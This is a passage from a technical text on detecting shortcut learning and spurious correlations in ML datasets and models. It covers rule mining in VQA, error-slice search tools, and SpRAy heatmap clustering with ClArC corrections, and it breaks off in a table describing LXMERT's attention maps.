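In a second case study, a researcher examined CoLA, an English dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. He widened "The" in the "will" pattern above to include similar words, and nine of ten matching development sentences were labeled "grammatical". But "The men will all" also matches the pattern and is ungrammatical, so he proposed adding sentences like it. He also found a pattern for "ungrammatical": a comma, two words and "in". It matched only two development sentences, and he thought it was safe to ignore.

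Jin and colleagues checked some of these fixes. After they removed the 15 "left" items from the test set, the number of patterns above a lower coverage threshold fell from 232 to 211, and the models' average accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.7%. They take this as a sign of a better dataset. But removing items that the models nearly always get right lowers the average no matter why the models get them right.

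In interviews about ShortcutLens, eight people who build language datasets, three of whom had worked on SpaCE2021, all said that the tool helped them explore shortcuts systematically. One already knew that sentences with "palm left" were easy for models, and used the tool to discover that the same was true of other nouns before "left". Several wanted to edit the data inside the tool, and one wanted more abstract patterns, such as logical structure. The interviews recorded opinions after a demonstration and did not compare ShortcutLens with another tool. ShortcutLens also cannot find cues that depend on a word's absence or on how many times it occurs.

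### Rules that join questions and images

Coverage and productivity describe a dataset, so they are the same for every model trained on it. To see whether a model uses the word in the earlier example, the builder can compare the model's accuracy on the 160 items that follow the pattern with its accuracy on the 40 exceptions, as with the yellow and green bananas. Removing all 200 items from the dataset would also remove the exceptions, which are the only items that can show whether a model relies on the word.

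Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, built a test called VQA-CounterExamples from exceptions of this kind in VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP was made. Earlier tests, including GQA-OOD's measure of accuracy on rare answers, were based on regularities between questions and answers, but Dancette and colleagues also included the image. They ran an object detector on every image and turned each training example into a list of the words in the question, the objects in the image and the answer. A program then searched these lists for items that often occur together.

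The result is a set of rules such as "what" + "sport" + a racket in the image → "tennis". This rule matches 667 training examples and gives the right answer for 98% of them. These two figures, which the paper calls support and confidence, correspond to coverage and productivity. The program kept rules that matched about eight or more training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. If two rules had the same conditions but different answers, it kept the more accurate one. It also dropped a rule if a simpler one gave the same answer more accurately.

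About 1.12 million rules remained, more than the number of training examples, because many rules overlap. Roughly 90% combine words with objects, so searching the questions alone would have missed them.

The tennis rule fails on a validation question that asks what sport the field in the background is for, because the picture contains a racket but the answer is soccer. Dancette and colleagues collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. They called another 147,681 questions "easy" because at least one matching rule gives the correct answer, and left out the 3,375 that no rule matches.

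| Model | All questions (%) | Counterexamples (%) | Easy questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 44.1 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| SAN | 55.6 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| BUTD | 63.5 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 32.9 | 77.7 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 39.2 | 80.5 |

The four models that use the image score 29 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than they do overall. BLOCK scores slightly higher than BUTD overall but a point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage comes from questions answerable with a simple rule.

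These models date from 2021 or earlier, and shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. "Yes" and "no" are much less common answers among the counterexamples, which makes guessing harder, and some of the questions are probably difficult for other reasons. A model giving the same wrong answer as the rule is better evidence of a shortcut. One rule outputs "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matches 31 validation questions and is wrong on four. BUTD and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, including those four.

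Dancette and colleagues list eleven rules with perfect agreement of this kind. Nine of them match ten or fewer validation questions, and all eleven come from a search through a huge number of rules, so a few could agree with the models by luck.

None of the seven bias-reduction methods tested on BUTD raised its accuracy on the counterexamples by more than half a point, although six of them had raised its accuracy on VQA-CP by 4 to 19 points. The method with the largest gain on VQA-CP lowered BUTD's accuracy on the easy questions by nearly 15 points.

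### Searching the errors by subgroup

Rule mining starts with the data. Subgroup search starts with the model's results and looks for a kind of input on which it does unusually badly. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition: a group *S* is an "error slice" if

mean error in *S* − mean error overall > τ

where τ is a threshold that the builder chooses. If a detector misses 10% of all pedestrians but 30% of those photographed at dusk, the difference is 20 points, and a threshold of 15 would flag dusk.

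The simplest way to form groups is to use descriptions that come with the data. *ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) does this for image models. It loads the model's predictions and a table that describes each image and object, including the illumination, a pedestrian's age and how many of their pixels are visible. The user types a query to select rows of the table, and the tool shows the selection in histograms, scatter plots and the images. The user can then narrow the selection by drawing a box around points in a plot.

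In the case study, the model detected pedestrians in synthetic street scenes. The analyst queried the table for missed pedestrians who were in the highest safety category and not hidden behind anything, and found 40. A plot of their horizontal positions showed that all but four were at the edges of the images. The frame had cut most of these off, leaving them barely visible. The analyst then plotted position against the number of visible pixels and found that the model had also missed some large pedestrians, including one in the middle of an image, although it had detected people sitting in a tree or hiding behind one.

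The team told the developers that the model sometimes missed large pedestrians, and that the safety labels were an unfair standard for judging it because they gave the highest category to people who were barely visible. Haedecke and colleagues say that both findings led to improvements in the next release.

The query selected only misses, though, and a builder needs the successes too. If nine out of ten pedestrians in the highest category stand near the edge of the image, a detector that works equally well everywhere would be expected to have 36 of its 40 misses there. Running the query again without the condition that the model missed the pedestrian counts all the matching pedestrians, and the builder needs that total to calculate an error rate.

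A model can also have a high error rate on a group for reasons other than a shortcut. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a benchmark of 886 test cases for programs that search for such groups. In 520 of them, the training data contains a planted correlation that fails for the group. In the others, the group is rare or has wrong labels. These three causes can look the same in a list of high-error groups, but each requires a different fix.

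### Finding groups without labels

ScrutinAI depends on its table, and few real photographs come with one. Some newer tools form the groups from the images instead. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors. For each wrong detection and each missed object, it uses a vision model to convert the object and its surroundings into vectors, then clusters the vectors. Language models then write an explanation of what the errors in each cluster have in common. The user can inspect the clusters on a map and create a new group by selecting a region or typing a description.

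For a car detector, the program found 13 groups. One consisted mostly of airport scenes and another of motorcycles, where only 12% of the detections were cars. An expert who noticed some snow typed a query for cars in snowy weather. The resulting group had five false detections, eight missed cars and, judging by its precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27, only three correct detections. The query searched only the explanations of errors, and the program added correct detections afterwards if they were similar enough. The low scores therefore justify a closer look at snowy scenes, but they are a poor estimate of how well the detector works in snow.

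The written explanations can also be wrong. According to one explanation, a dog detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of dogs, but more likely the towels and pillows hid parts of the dogs. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) warns of this risk whenever a separate model writes the explanation, because that model has no access to how the first model reached its output.

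The groups were still useful for choosing training data. Yan and colleagues trained a person detector for one more round on images similar to those in eight weak groups that experts had saved. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, depending on how they chose the images. Training for one more round on the original data instead lowered it to 0.727.

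Searching a model's errors does not reveal a shortcut if the test data has the same bias as the training data. About 75% of ImageNet's images of leatherback sea turtles show a beach. If every turtle in the test set were also on a beach, a network that recognised only sand would label them all correctly. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches the training images directly. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to represent each image as vectors. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then re-expresses each vector using a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as sand or a turtle's shell.

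For each class and concept, the program hides the part of the image where the concept appears and measures how much CLIP's match with the class name weakens. It also keeps only that part and measures how much of the match remains. Concepts with a high average on these two measures are "target" concepts, which belong to the class, and the rest are "context" concepts. A context concept counts as a "bias" concept if its strength in the images of that class is more than one standard deviation above the average for context concepts.

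This requires no labels for backgrounds or other attributes, but it uses CLIP to determine what belongs to the class. If CLIP itself relied heavily on sand to recognise sea turtles, the program could classify sand as part of the turtle.

Choi and colleagues tested the program on three datasets with known spurious features by having it retrieve ten images containing each feature. On NICO++, the hardest dataset, 73–74% of the retrieved images were correct, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the program and two earlier methods all scored 100%. In ordinary datasets, the program found associations that nobody had annotated, such as one between ice rinks and New York City.

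They also divided ImageNet's validation images into four groups, by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and tested 34 existing models. Accuracy was generally highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias concept was strong, and lowest when both were weak. The models therefore seem to benefit from the usual background but depend more on the object. The comparison is imperfect because a turtle in an unusual place may also be in an unusual pose.

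A third approach uses the model's rankings, which is helpful when there is no right answer to count errors against. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, study models that rank images by how well they match a text query. One program writes a caption for every image, and another extracts the things that the captions mention. For each thing *e*, such as a smile, they calculate

Δ(*e*) = share of top-ranked images with *e* − share of all images with *e*

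When a model called AIMv2 was used to search a set of portraits for "person", smiling was 12 percentage points more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole set. Fifteen of the associations found across several models could be checked on a second set of portraits, and 14 had the same direction there. On four datasets, the identified attributes also predicted which images one CLIP model would rank at the top, with an average AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

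Mistakes in the captions need not reverse the result. If the captioning program mentions a smile in 80% of the images that contain one and in 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 10 percentage points shows up as (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 points. This assumes the same error rates in the top-ranked images as elsewhere. If the top-ranked images are sharper, the program may simply detect more of the smiles in them.

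### Patterns that arise by chance

All of these programs examine many candidates, so some will seem strongly linked to a label by chance. Suppose that half of a dataset's items are "true", and that 1,000 words with no connection to the label occur in ten items each. About 55 of those words will have eight or more "true" items, and about 55 others will have eight or more "false" ones. The earlier word's split, 160 out of 200, is far too lopsided to be explained by chance.

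*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS for checking whether chance could explain a pattern in a model's errors. JANUS randomly reassigns a property, such as length, among the questions. It repeats this many times with different properties to see how large a difference in error rates chance can produce, and uses the result to set a threshold. A pattern that passes the threshold must then appear again in separate data, in the same direction and with a difference of at least ten points.

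JANUS was tried on 160 questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer from linked tables. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the rest. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved these long chains. It confirmed none in samples from two public benchmarks.

That negative result is weak evidence because the samples were small. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real ten-point difference less than 4% of the time, and it needed a difference of at least 36 points to succeed in about 80% of runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many patterns, selected the same six patterns and produced fewer false reports when there was nothing to find. A builder can therefore use the standard correction, but should still check the surviving patterns on new data.

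### From a pattern to a shortcut

A pattern that survives these checks is real, but the model may not have learned it. Dancette and colleagues found over a million rules in one dataset, and one can't tell from the counts which of them a given network uses. Even a high error rate on the exceptions to a rule is indirect evidence, because exceptions are often unusual in several ways at once. To find out whether the network relies on a suspected cue, the builder has to edit that cue alone, as with the recoloured bananas.

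*S²COPE* (2026) applies both stages to photographs of skin lesions, in a dataset where coloured calibration patches appear alongside benign lesions. The program generated concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any labels for the patches, which gave the researchers a candidate shortcut. They then inserted a patch into each test image of a malignant lesion that a classifier had got right, and the classifier got 74.9% of the altered images wrong. A figure close to zero would have meant that the patches were a regularity in the data but that this classifier did not depend on them.

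The researchers used the concepts to filter out images with patches, catching 83.4% of them, and retrained the classifier on the remaining images. This reduced the problem, but most of it remained, as inserting a patch still caused errors on 59.9% of the malignant images the retrained classifier had got right. An inserted patch might also cause errors by covering part of the lesion or looking out of place. A builder can check for this by inserting a shape that has the same size and position but does not resemble the patches in the training data.

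## Grouping heatmaps to find decision strategies

A heatmap can expose a cue that nobody thought to label, because an attribution method computes it from the network's own response to an image. But each heatmap explains only one output. One classifier used a copyright tag as its cue for horses, and the tag appears on about a fifth of the horse photographs in a well-known dataset. A developer who inspects the heatmaps of five random horse photographs from that dataset has a one-in-three chance of seeing none with the tag. If a cue occurs in only 2% of the images, the chance of missing it is still 36% after 50 heatmaps. One suspicious heatmap also doesn't show how many other answers depend on the same cue.

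*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). A program computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, and a person inspects each group. Ideally, a group corresponds to one decision strategy, such as recognising the animal or the tag.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

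SpRAy usually starts from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides a network's output score among the input pixels. It begins with the score for one answer, such as "horse", and works backwards one layer at a time. At each step, it divides a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

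*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₘ *z*ₘⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j* in the later layer, and *z*ᵢⱼ is neuron *i*'s contribution to neuron *j*, typically the activation of *i* times the connection weight. The inner sum runs over all neurons *m* that feed *j*.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 8, and two neurons contribute to it in a ratio of 3 to 1, so their relevances are 6 and 2. If a pixel supplies half of the first neuron's input and a quarter of the second's, its relevance is 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. A pixel can also have negative relevance, which means it counted against the answer.

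The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels *p* add up to the network's output for the image *x*:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

This conservation property lets a builder add up the relevance inside any region and compare regions by number instead of by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for networks learning the Atari game Breakout. They divided the average relevance of the pixels in each object by the average for the whole screen, and tracked the result during training. The ball became relevant first, then the paddle, and finally the corners, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the bricks. A builder could also measure a suspected shortcut by adding up the relevance inside the tag in every image.

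A heatmap can conserve relevance and still be incorrect. For example, the flat rule, a variant of LRP, conserves relevance but divides it equally among a neuron's inputs, ignoring what each contributed.

The choice between variants is partly technical. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the basic rule divides by their sum, 0.1, and turns a relevance of 1 into 50 and −49. Another variant adds a small number to the denominator to prevent such large values. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they get no relevance under the basic rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer for the Atari games, which have black backgrounds. Two heatmaps of the same answer can differ because of the rule alone, so a builder should use the same rule for all heatmaps in a comparison.

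### From heatmaps to groups

With the heatmaps for one class in hand, SpRAy proceeds as follows:

1. The program shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it more robust.
2. It builds a graph in which each heatmap is a node with connections to its most similar neighbours. The weight of a connection can be *s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ and close to 0 for very different ones. The builder chooses σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
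3. It calculates the graph's normalised Laplacian, *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*. *S* is the table of weights, *D* is a diagonal matrix that contains the sum of each row of *S*, and *I* is the identity matrix.
4. It calculates the eigenvalues of *L* and sorts them, smallest first. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the graph consists of several parts with no connections between them, *L* has one eigenvalue of zero for each part. If there are weak connections between the parts, some of these eigenvalues rise slightly above zero, but a large gap still separates them from the rest. The number of eigenvalues before the gap suggests the number of groups.
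5. It uses the first few eigenvectors as new coordinates for the heatmaps. To make a map that a person can explore, it projects these onto two dimensions, often with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
6. A person looks at the images and heatmaps in each group and works out what they have in common.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left the other zeros and all other digits white. The network can therefore identify the red zeros by colour alone, but it needs shape to identify the white ones.

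A smaller example with two red and two white zeros shows how the eigenvalues reveal the groups. Suppose the heatmaps of two zeros of the same colour have a similarity of 0.9. The table compares two possible similarities between the heatmaps of a red zero and a white zero, and it leaves out each heatmap's similarity to itself.

| Similarity of red to white | Eigenvalues of *L* | Largest gap | Suggested groups |
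|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.36, 1.82, 1.82 | after the second | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | after the first | 1 |

In the first row, the second eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), with the red zeros listed first, so this coordinate alone separates the two colours.

On the real data, the map has two distinct clusters, which Delzer and Bender interpret as classification by colour and classification by shape. A person comparing the heatmaps by eye could easily miss this difference, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. SpRAy can also use relevance scores from a later layer of the network, where different channels may respond to colour and to shape. These scores don't form a readable picture, but SpRAy can still group them.

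However, two clusters do not prove that the network uses two strategies. A red digit has no green or blue component, so its heatmap may differ from that of a white digit even if the network ignores colour. The builder can find out whether the network uses colour by painting the red zeros white and some sevens red, then checking whether the answers change.

### The copyright tag and the blue border

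Lapuschkin and colleagues made edits of this kind to test a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, and was not a deep network. For some horse photographs, its heatmaps had the most relevance in the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. These tags were characteristic of the horse pictures, and nobody who used the benchmark had noticed.

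Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", which shows that the classifier needed the tag for those photographs. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse", so the tag could produce that answer without a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network trained on the same data, and that network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider.

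Researchers had already found the tag by examining individual heatmaps. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the classifier's horse images, it produced four groups. They interpreted these as a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other surroundings typical of riding. The tag accounts for two groups, presumably because resizing pictures of different shapes puts it in different places. The number of groups is therefore only a rough guide to the number of strategies. SpRAy also can't name the groups, so somebody has to recognise the tag and decide that it is irrelevant.

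The more impressive result was a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses. Its eigenvalues for the class "aeroplane" had large gaps, and one group of heatmaps had a lot of relevance at the borders of the images. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue because the photographs showed sky. Changing how the images were padded strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this cue when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Searching the original photographs could not have revealed the padding either, because the software added it later.

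Heatmaps can also reveal a strategy that is only arguably a shortcut. A network that played the Atari game Video Pinball scored better than people, but its heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. Recordings showed that it controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. This is a legitimate solution if the task is to score points in this program, but as a way to play pinball it would probably fail on a real machine, which tolerates much less nudging.

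### Using the groups to correct a model

Early applications of SpRAy covered sets of a few hundred images and required much manual work. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended it to datasets with hundreds of classes and millions of images, such as ImageNet. They automated more of the analysis and used statistics on the heatmaps to identify classes with suspicious cues, so that a person could concentrate on those classes. They also applied the method to photographs of faces and skin lesions.

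Once a builder has found a cue, the simplest correction is to delete every image that contains it and retrain. But this also discards anything else the network could have learned from those images, and retraining may be expensive. Anders and colleagues therefore developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which changes how an existing network uses the cue.

ClArC first needs a direction *v* in the network's internal activations that represents the cue. For the copyright tag, the builder could train a linear classifier to separate the activations of horse images with and without the tag, then use the classifier's weights as *v*. A later version uses the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which is less sensitive to noise. All the images should belong to the same class, because if tagged horses were compared with untagged cars, *v* would also capture the difference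 between horses and cars.

The variant called P-ClArC then inserts a layer that replaces every activation vector *a* with

*h*(*a*) = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*a* + *vv*ᵀ*z*

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average activation vector of the images without the tag. If an image has a value of 8 along the tag direction and the untagged images average 1, the layer changes the 8 to 1 and leaves everything else as it was. The later layers then have nearly the same evidence of a tag for every image.

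A-ClArC does the opposite and adds the tag signal to images of all classes. At first the network would tend to classify everything as a horse, so it needs further training, in which the tag no longer helps to tell the classes apart. RR-ClArC, a later variant, continues training with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to a change along *v*, without inserting a layer.

All three depend on having the right direction. If the tag direction overlaps with features of real horses, removing it also removes useful evidence. P-ClArC also applies the same change to every class. Suppressing snow in a wolf detector, for example, would harm a class such as "ski slope", for which snow is valid evidence.

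Another approach, "Right for the Right Reasons", penalises relevance in parts of the image that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Anders and colleagues point out that all methods that train on explanations this way have a weakness, because other researchers have shown that one can manipulate a network to produce almost arbitrary heatmaps without changing its predictions. A heatmap that looks right after such training is therefore poor evidence that the shortcut is gone, and the builder has to repeat the test with an edited cue.

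### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

The aeroplane network's cue came from image preparation. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same problem in brain scans. Skull-stripping is a routine step that removes everything except the brain from a scan. It improves accuracy but also creates a sharp artificial edge around the brain.

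The study used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex, and kept all of a person's scans in the same part of the data. Each scan had eight versions, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each set of four, one version kept the original shades of grey, and the other three turned every point black or white at a low, middle or high brightness threshold. The black-and-white versions contained shapes but no texture.

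For each version, they trained a small network up to 30 times, using ten splits of the data and three random starting points. They also tested the networks on scans from two Austrian studies. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Shades in the scan | Whole head, original data | Brain only, original data | Whole head, Austrian data | Brain only, Austrian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
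| Low threshold | about 62.5 | 78.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Middle threshold | 72.7 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| High threshold | 78.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 | about 68 |

On the original data, removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points, and removing the texture afterwards made little difference. Fewer than a tenth of the statistical comparisons between the network given grey brain-only images and those given black-and-white versions were significant. These comparisons could have missed moderate differences, because each test set had roughly 300 scans from only about 54 people.

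Networks with equal accuracy may still use different features, so Tinauer and colleagues compared the heatmaps numerically. The heatmaps of the grey brain-only network had an average correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the black-and-white brain-only networks, but only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of the whole-head networks. Relevance was concentrated at the edge of the brain. These results support the idea that the brain-only networks used similar shapes, although some of the similarity between their heatmaps may come from the black background their inputs share.

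In the out-of-distribution test on the Austrian data, the ten-point benefit of skull-stripping almost vanished. Tinauer and colleagues found that the stripped brains in the new data differed systematically in volume from those in the original data, which could explain the drop. But the whole-head network with the middle threshold also fell by 21 points, to about the level of always answering "healthy", so skull-stripping can't be the only cause. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from different studies, and differences between those studies may have affected the results.

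Whether these networks use a shortcut depends on the intended task. Brain tissue shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, which is why doctors measure brain volume, so the outline contains real evidence. Tinauer and colleagues hoped for a network that also detects finer changes in the tissue. A network that uses only volume is taking a shortcut if the task is to detect those changes, but not necessarily if the task is to recognise the disease. The artificial edge is a clearer problem, because its position depends on the software that removes the skull.

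### How well SpRAy recovers rare groups

In all these cases, the researchers had no complete list of which images the shortcut affected, so they couldn't measure how many of them SpRAy had found. Delzer and Bender could measure this because they ran SpRAy on five datasets with known cues. They then gave its groups to several correction methods.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Usable groups from SpRAy |
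|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | Both versions |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark | Symmetric version only |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender | Neither version |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | Asymmetric version only |
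| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle | Yes (one version) |

The first four datasets were small and extremely unbalanced, each with 1,000 images for training and validation combined. In the "symmetric" version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the "asymmetric" version, this was true of only one class, and the other was evenly split between images with and without the cue. The rarest combinations of cue and label had ten images each, eight for training and two for validation. The Follicles dataset kept its natural distribution, with 117 of its 1,507 images in the smallest group.

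Networks trained on this data relied heavily on the cues. On symmetric Squares, for example, the network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images but 51.1% accurate on a test set with groups of equal size. Its accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares. In the symmetric version, it assigned 21 images to the two rare groups, and 19 of them belonged there. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, it assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only six were correct. On Follicles, 63% of the images it assigned to the rarest group were correct.

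Even these results took considerable manual work, because automatic clustering of the eigenvector coordinates almost never produced usable groups. Delzer and Bender instead made many two-dimensional maps with different settings and drew the group boundaries by hand in ViRelAy, an interactive viewer. They used both t-SNE and UMAP, a similar projection method. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to split the large group, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

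The choice of layer for the relevance scores mattered most. For the background brightness in Squares, a middle layer worked better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. The researchers knew which cue they were looking for, so they could tell when a setting had worked. They acknowledge that a model builder without that knowledge might not have found the same groups.

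### Why small groups and complex cues are difficult

Small groups are hard to separate partly because of how the graph is built. If the program connects each heatmap to its 20 nearest neighbours, a heatmap in a group of ten must have at least 11 connections outside the group. Using fewer neighbours avoids this but can also split the large group. By comparison, the cue was present in half of the coloured zeros and about a fifth of the horse photographs, so these groups were much easier to separate.

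The heatmaps in a group also need to share a consistent pattern. Background brightness affects every Squares image in much the same way, but gender in a photograph is indicated by a combination of cues, such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and the shape of the chin. One heatmap may highlight a beard and another the hair, so ten images may share no pattern.

Cues that vary continuously cause a similar difficulty. Every CelebA Smiling image had a watermark that varied only in opacity, with no natural boundary between "transparent" and "opaque". Many follicles were close to the boundary between small and large. The heatmaps may then change gradually, with no gap between groups for the program to find.

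A rare but conspicuous feature can also hide the cue that a builder is looking for. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric version all of these showed healthy tissue. SpRAy separated the images with the bar instead of those with a different colour cast. For CelebA Blond, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed the gender and colour-cast groups. But the networks may also have learned the bar and the background as shortcuts, though nobody had labels to check this. If they did, a builder without a particular cue in mind would have wanted to find them.

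Clear heatmaps often led to poor groups on CelebA, while rather unclear ones worked well on Squares. Good clustering depends on heatmaps being similar within a group and different between groups, whether or not a person can interpret them.

### Corrections with true and recovered groups

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the direction of the cue. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high error. These four methods require a group label for each image.

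The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), doesn't need groups. A program makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's prediction changes, and a "teacher" judges whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose the program makes the watermark on a photograph of an unsmiling person more opaque, and the network's prediction changes to "smiling". The teacher labels the new image "not smiling", and CFKD adds it to the training data as a counterexample.

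The next table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, for the five dataset versions with usable SpRAy groups. Each pair gives the result with the true groups first, then the result with SpRAy's groups.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
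| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | 63.7 | 69.6 / 65.7 | 71.0 / 70.2 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 79.1 / 75.8 | 85.0 |

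The correction methods usually improved the networks somewhat with SpRAy's groups, but they generally did better with the true groups. The averages overstate SpRAy's performance because they leave out the four dataset versions for which it found no usable groups. P-ClArC improved every network with either kind of group. RR-ClArC had a slightly higher average but was less reliable, and it made the Follicles network worse when used with SpRAy's groups.

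CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions, but it did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17. The comparison favours CFKD in one respect, because its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. An expert would have had to judge about 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of the 1,000 originals, which may be more work than labelling the groups by hand. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so a replication by a separate team would be valuable.

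The other methods were tested under difficult conditions. DFR had only eight images per group for most datasets, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly because it had memorised them during training. The DFR paper recommends using new images for this reason. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

Settings were hard to choose for all four methods that use groups. With two validation images in a rare group, a network's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so about five out of 20 such versions would score 100%. This probably explains why a method sometimes did better with SpRAy's imperfect groups than with the true ones.

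Wrong labels in the validation set made this worse. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's groups to correct the CelebA Smiling network with RR-ClArC. One of the 20 versions with the best validation scores did almost as well on the test set as the best version with the true groups, so the correction had worked despite the faulty training labels. But the mislabelled validation images led them to choose a different version, which scored only 57.0%. A developer who can check only a few of SpRAy's labels by hand should therefore probably start with the validation images.

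## Inspecting attention in visual question answering

Many questions about an image depend on how its parts relate to each other, which a heatmap does not show. To find the fruit to the left of the cup, a network has to link the word "cup" to an object, and that object to its neighbour. A developer might hope to find these links in a transformer's attention maps.

VisQA, a 2021 tool by Jaunet and colleagues, was one of the first detailed attempts to use attention maps interactively to judge whether a network is reasoning or exploiting a bias. The networks it was built for are out of date, but the group ran experiments to test several of the observations they made with it, so it is a good case for examining how much attention maps reveal about a network's reasoning.

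### A small network with 136 attention maps

The network in VisQA is a small version of LXMERT, the strongest model in the GQA-OOD comparison. A separate object detector picks out 36 objects in each photograph and draws a box around each. For every object, it passes the network 2,048 numbers that describe the object's appearance and four that give the position of its box. If the detector misses an object, most of the information about it never reaches the network.

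The question enters as a list of words and word fragments, with a special marker at the start. Words and objects first go through separate streams of layers, one for language and one for vision. In five further layers, the two streams exchange information. Each kind of layer has four heads, which gives 136 attention maps per question:

| What the heads mix | Layers | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
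| Words with words, before the streams meet | 9 | 36 |
| Objects with objects, before the streams meet | 5 | 20 |
| Words updated from objects | 5 | 20 |
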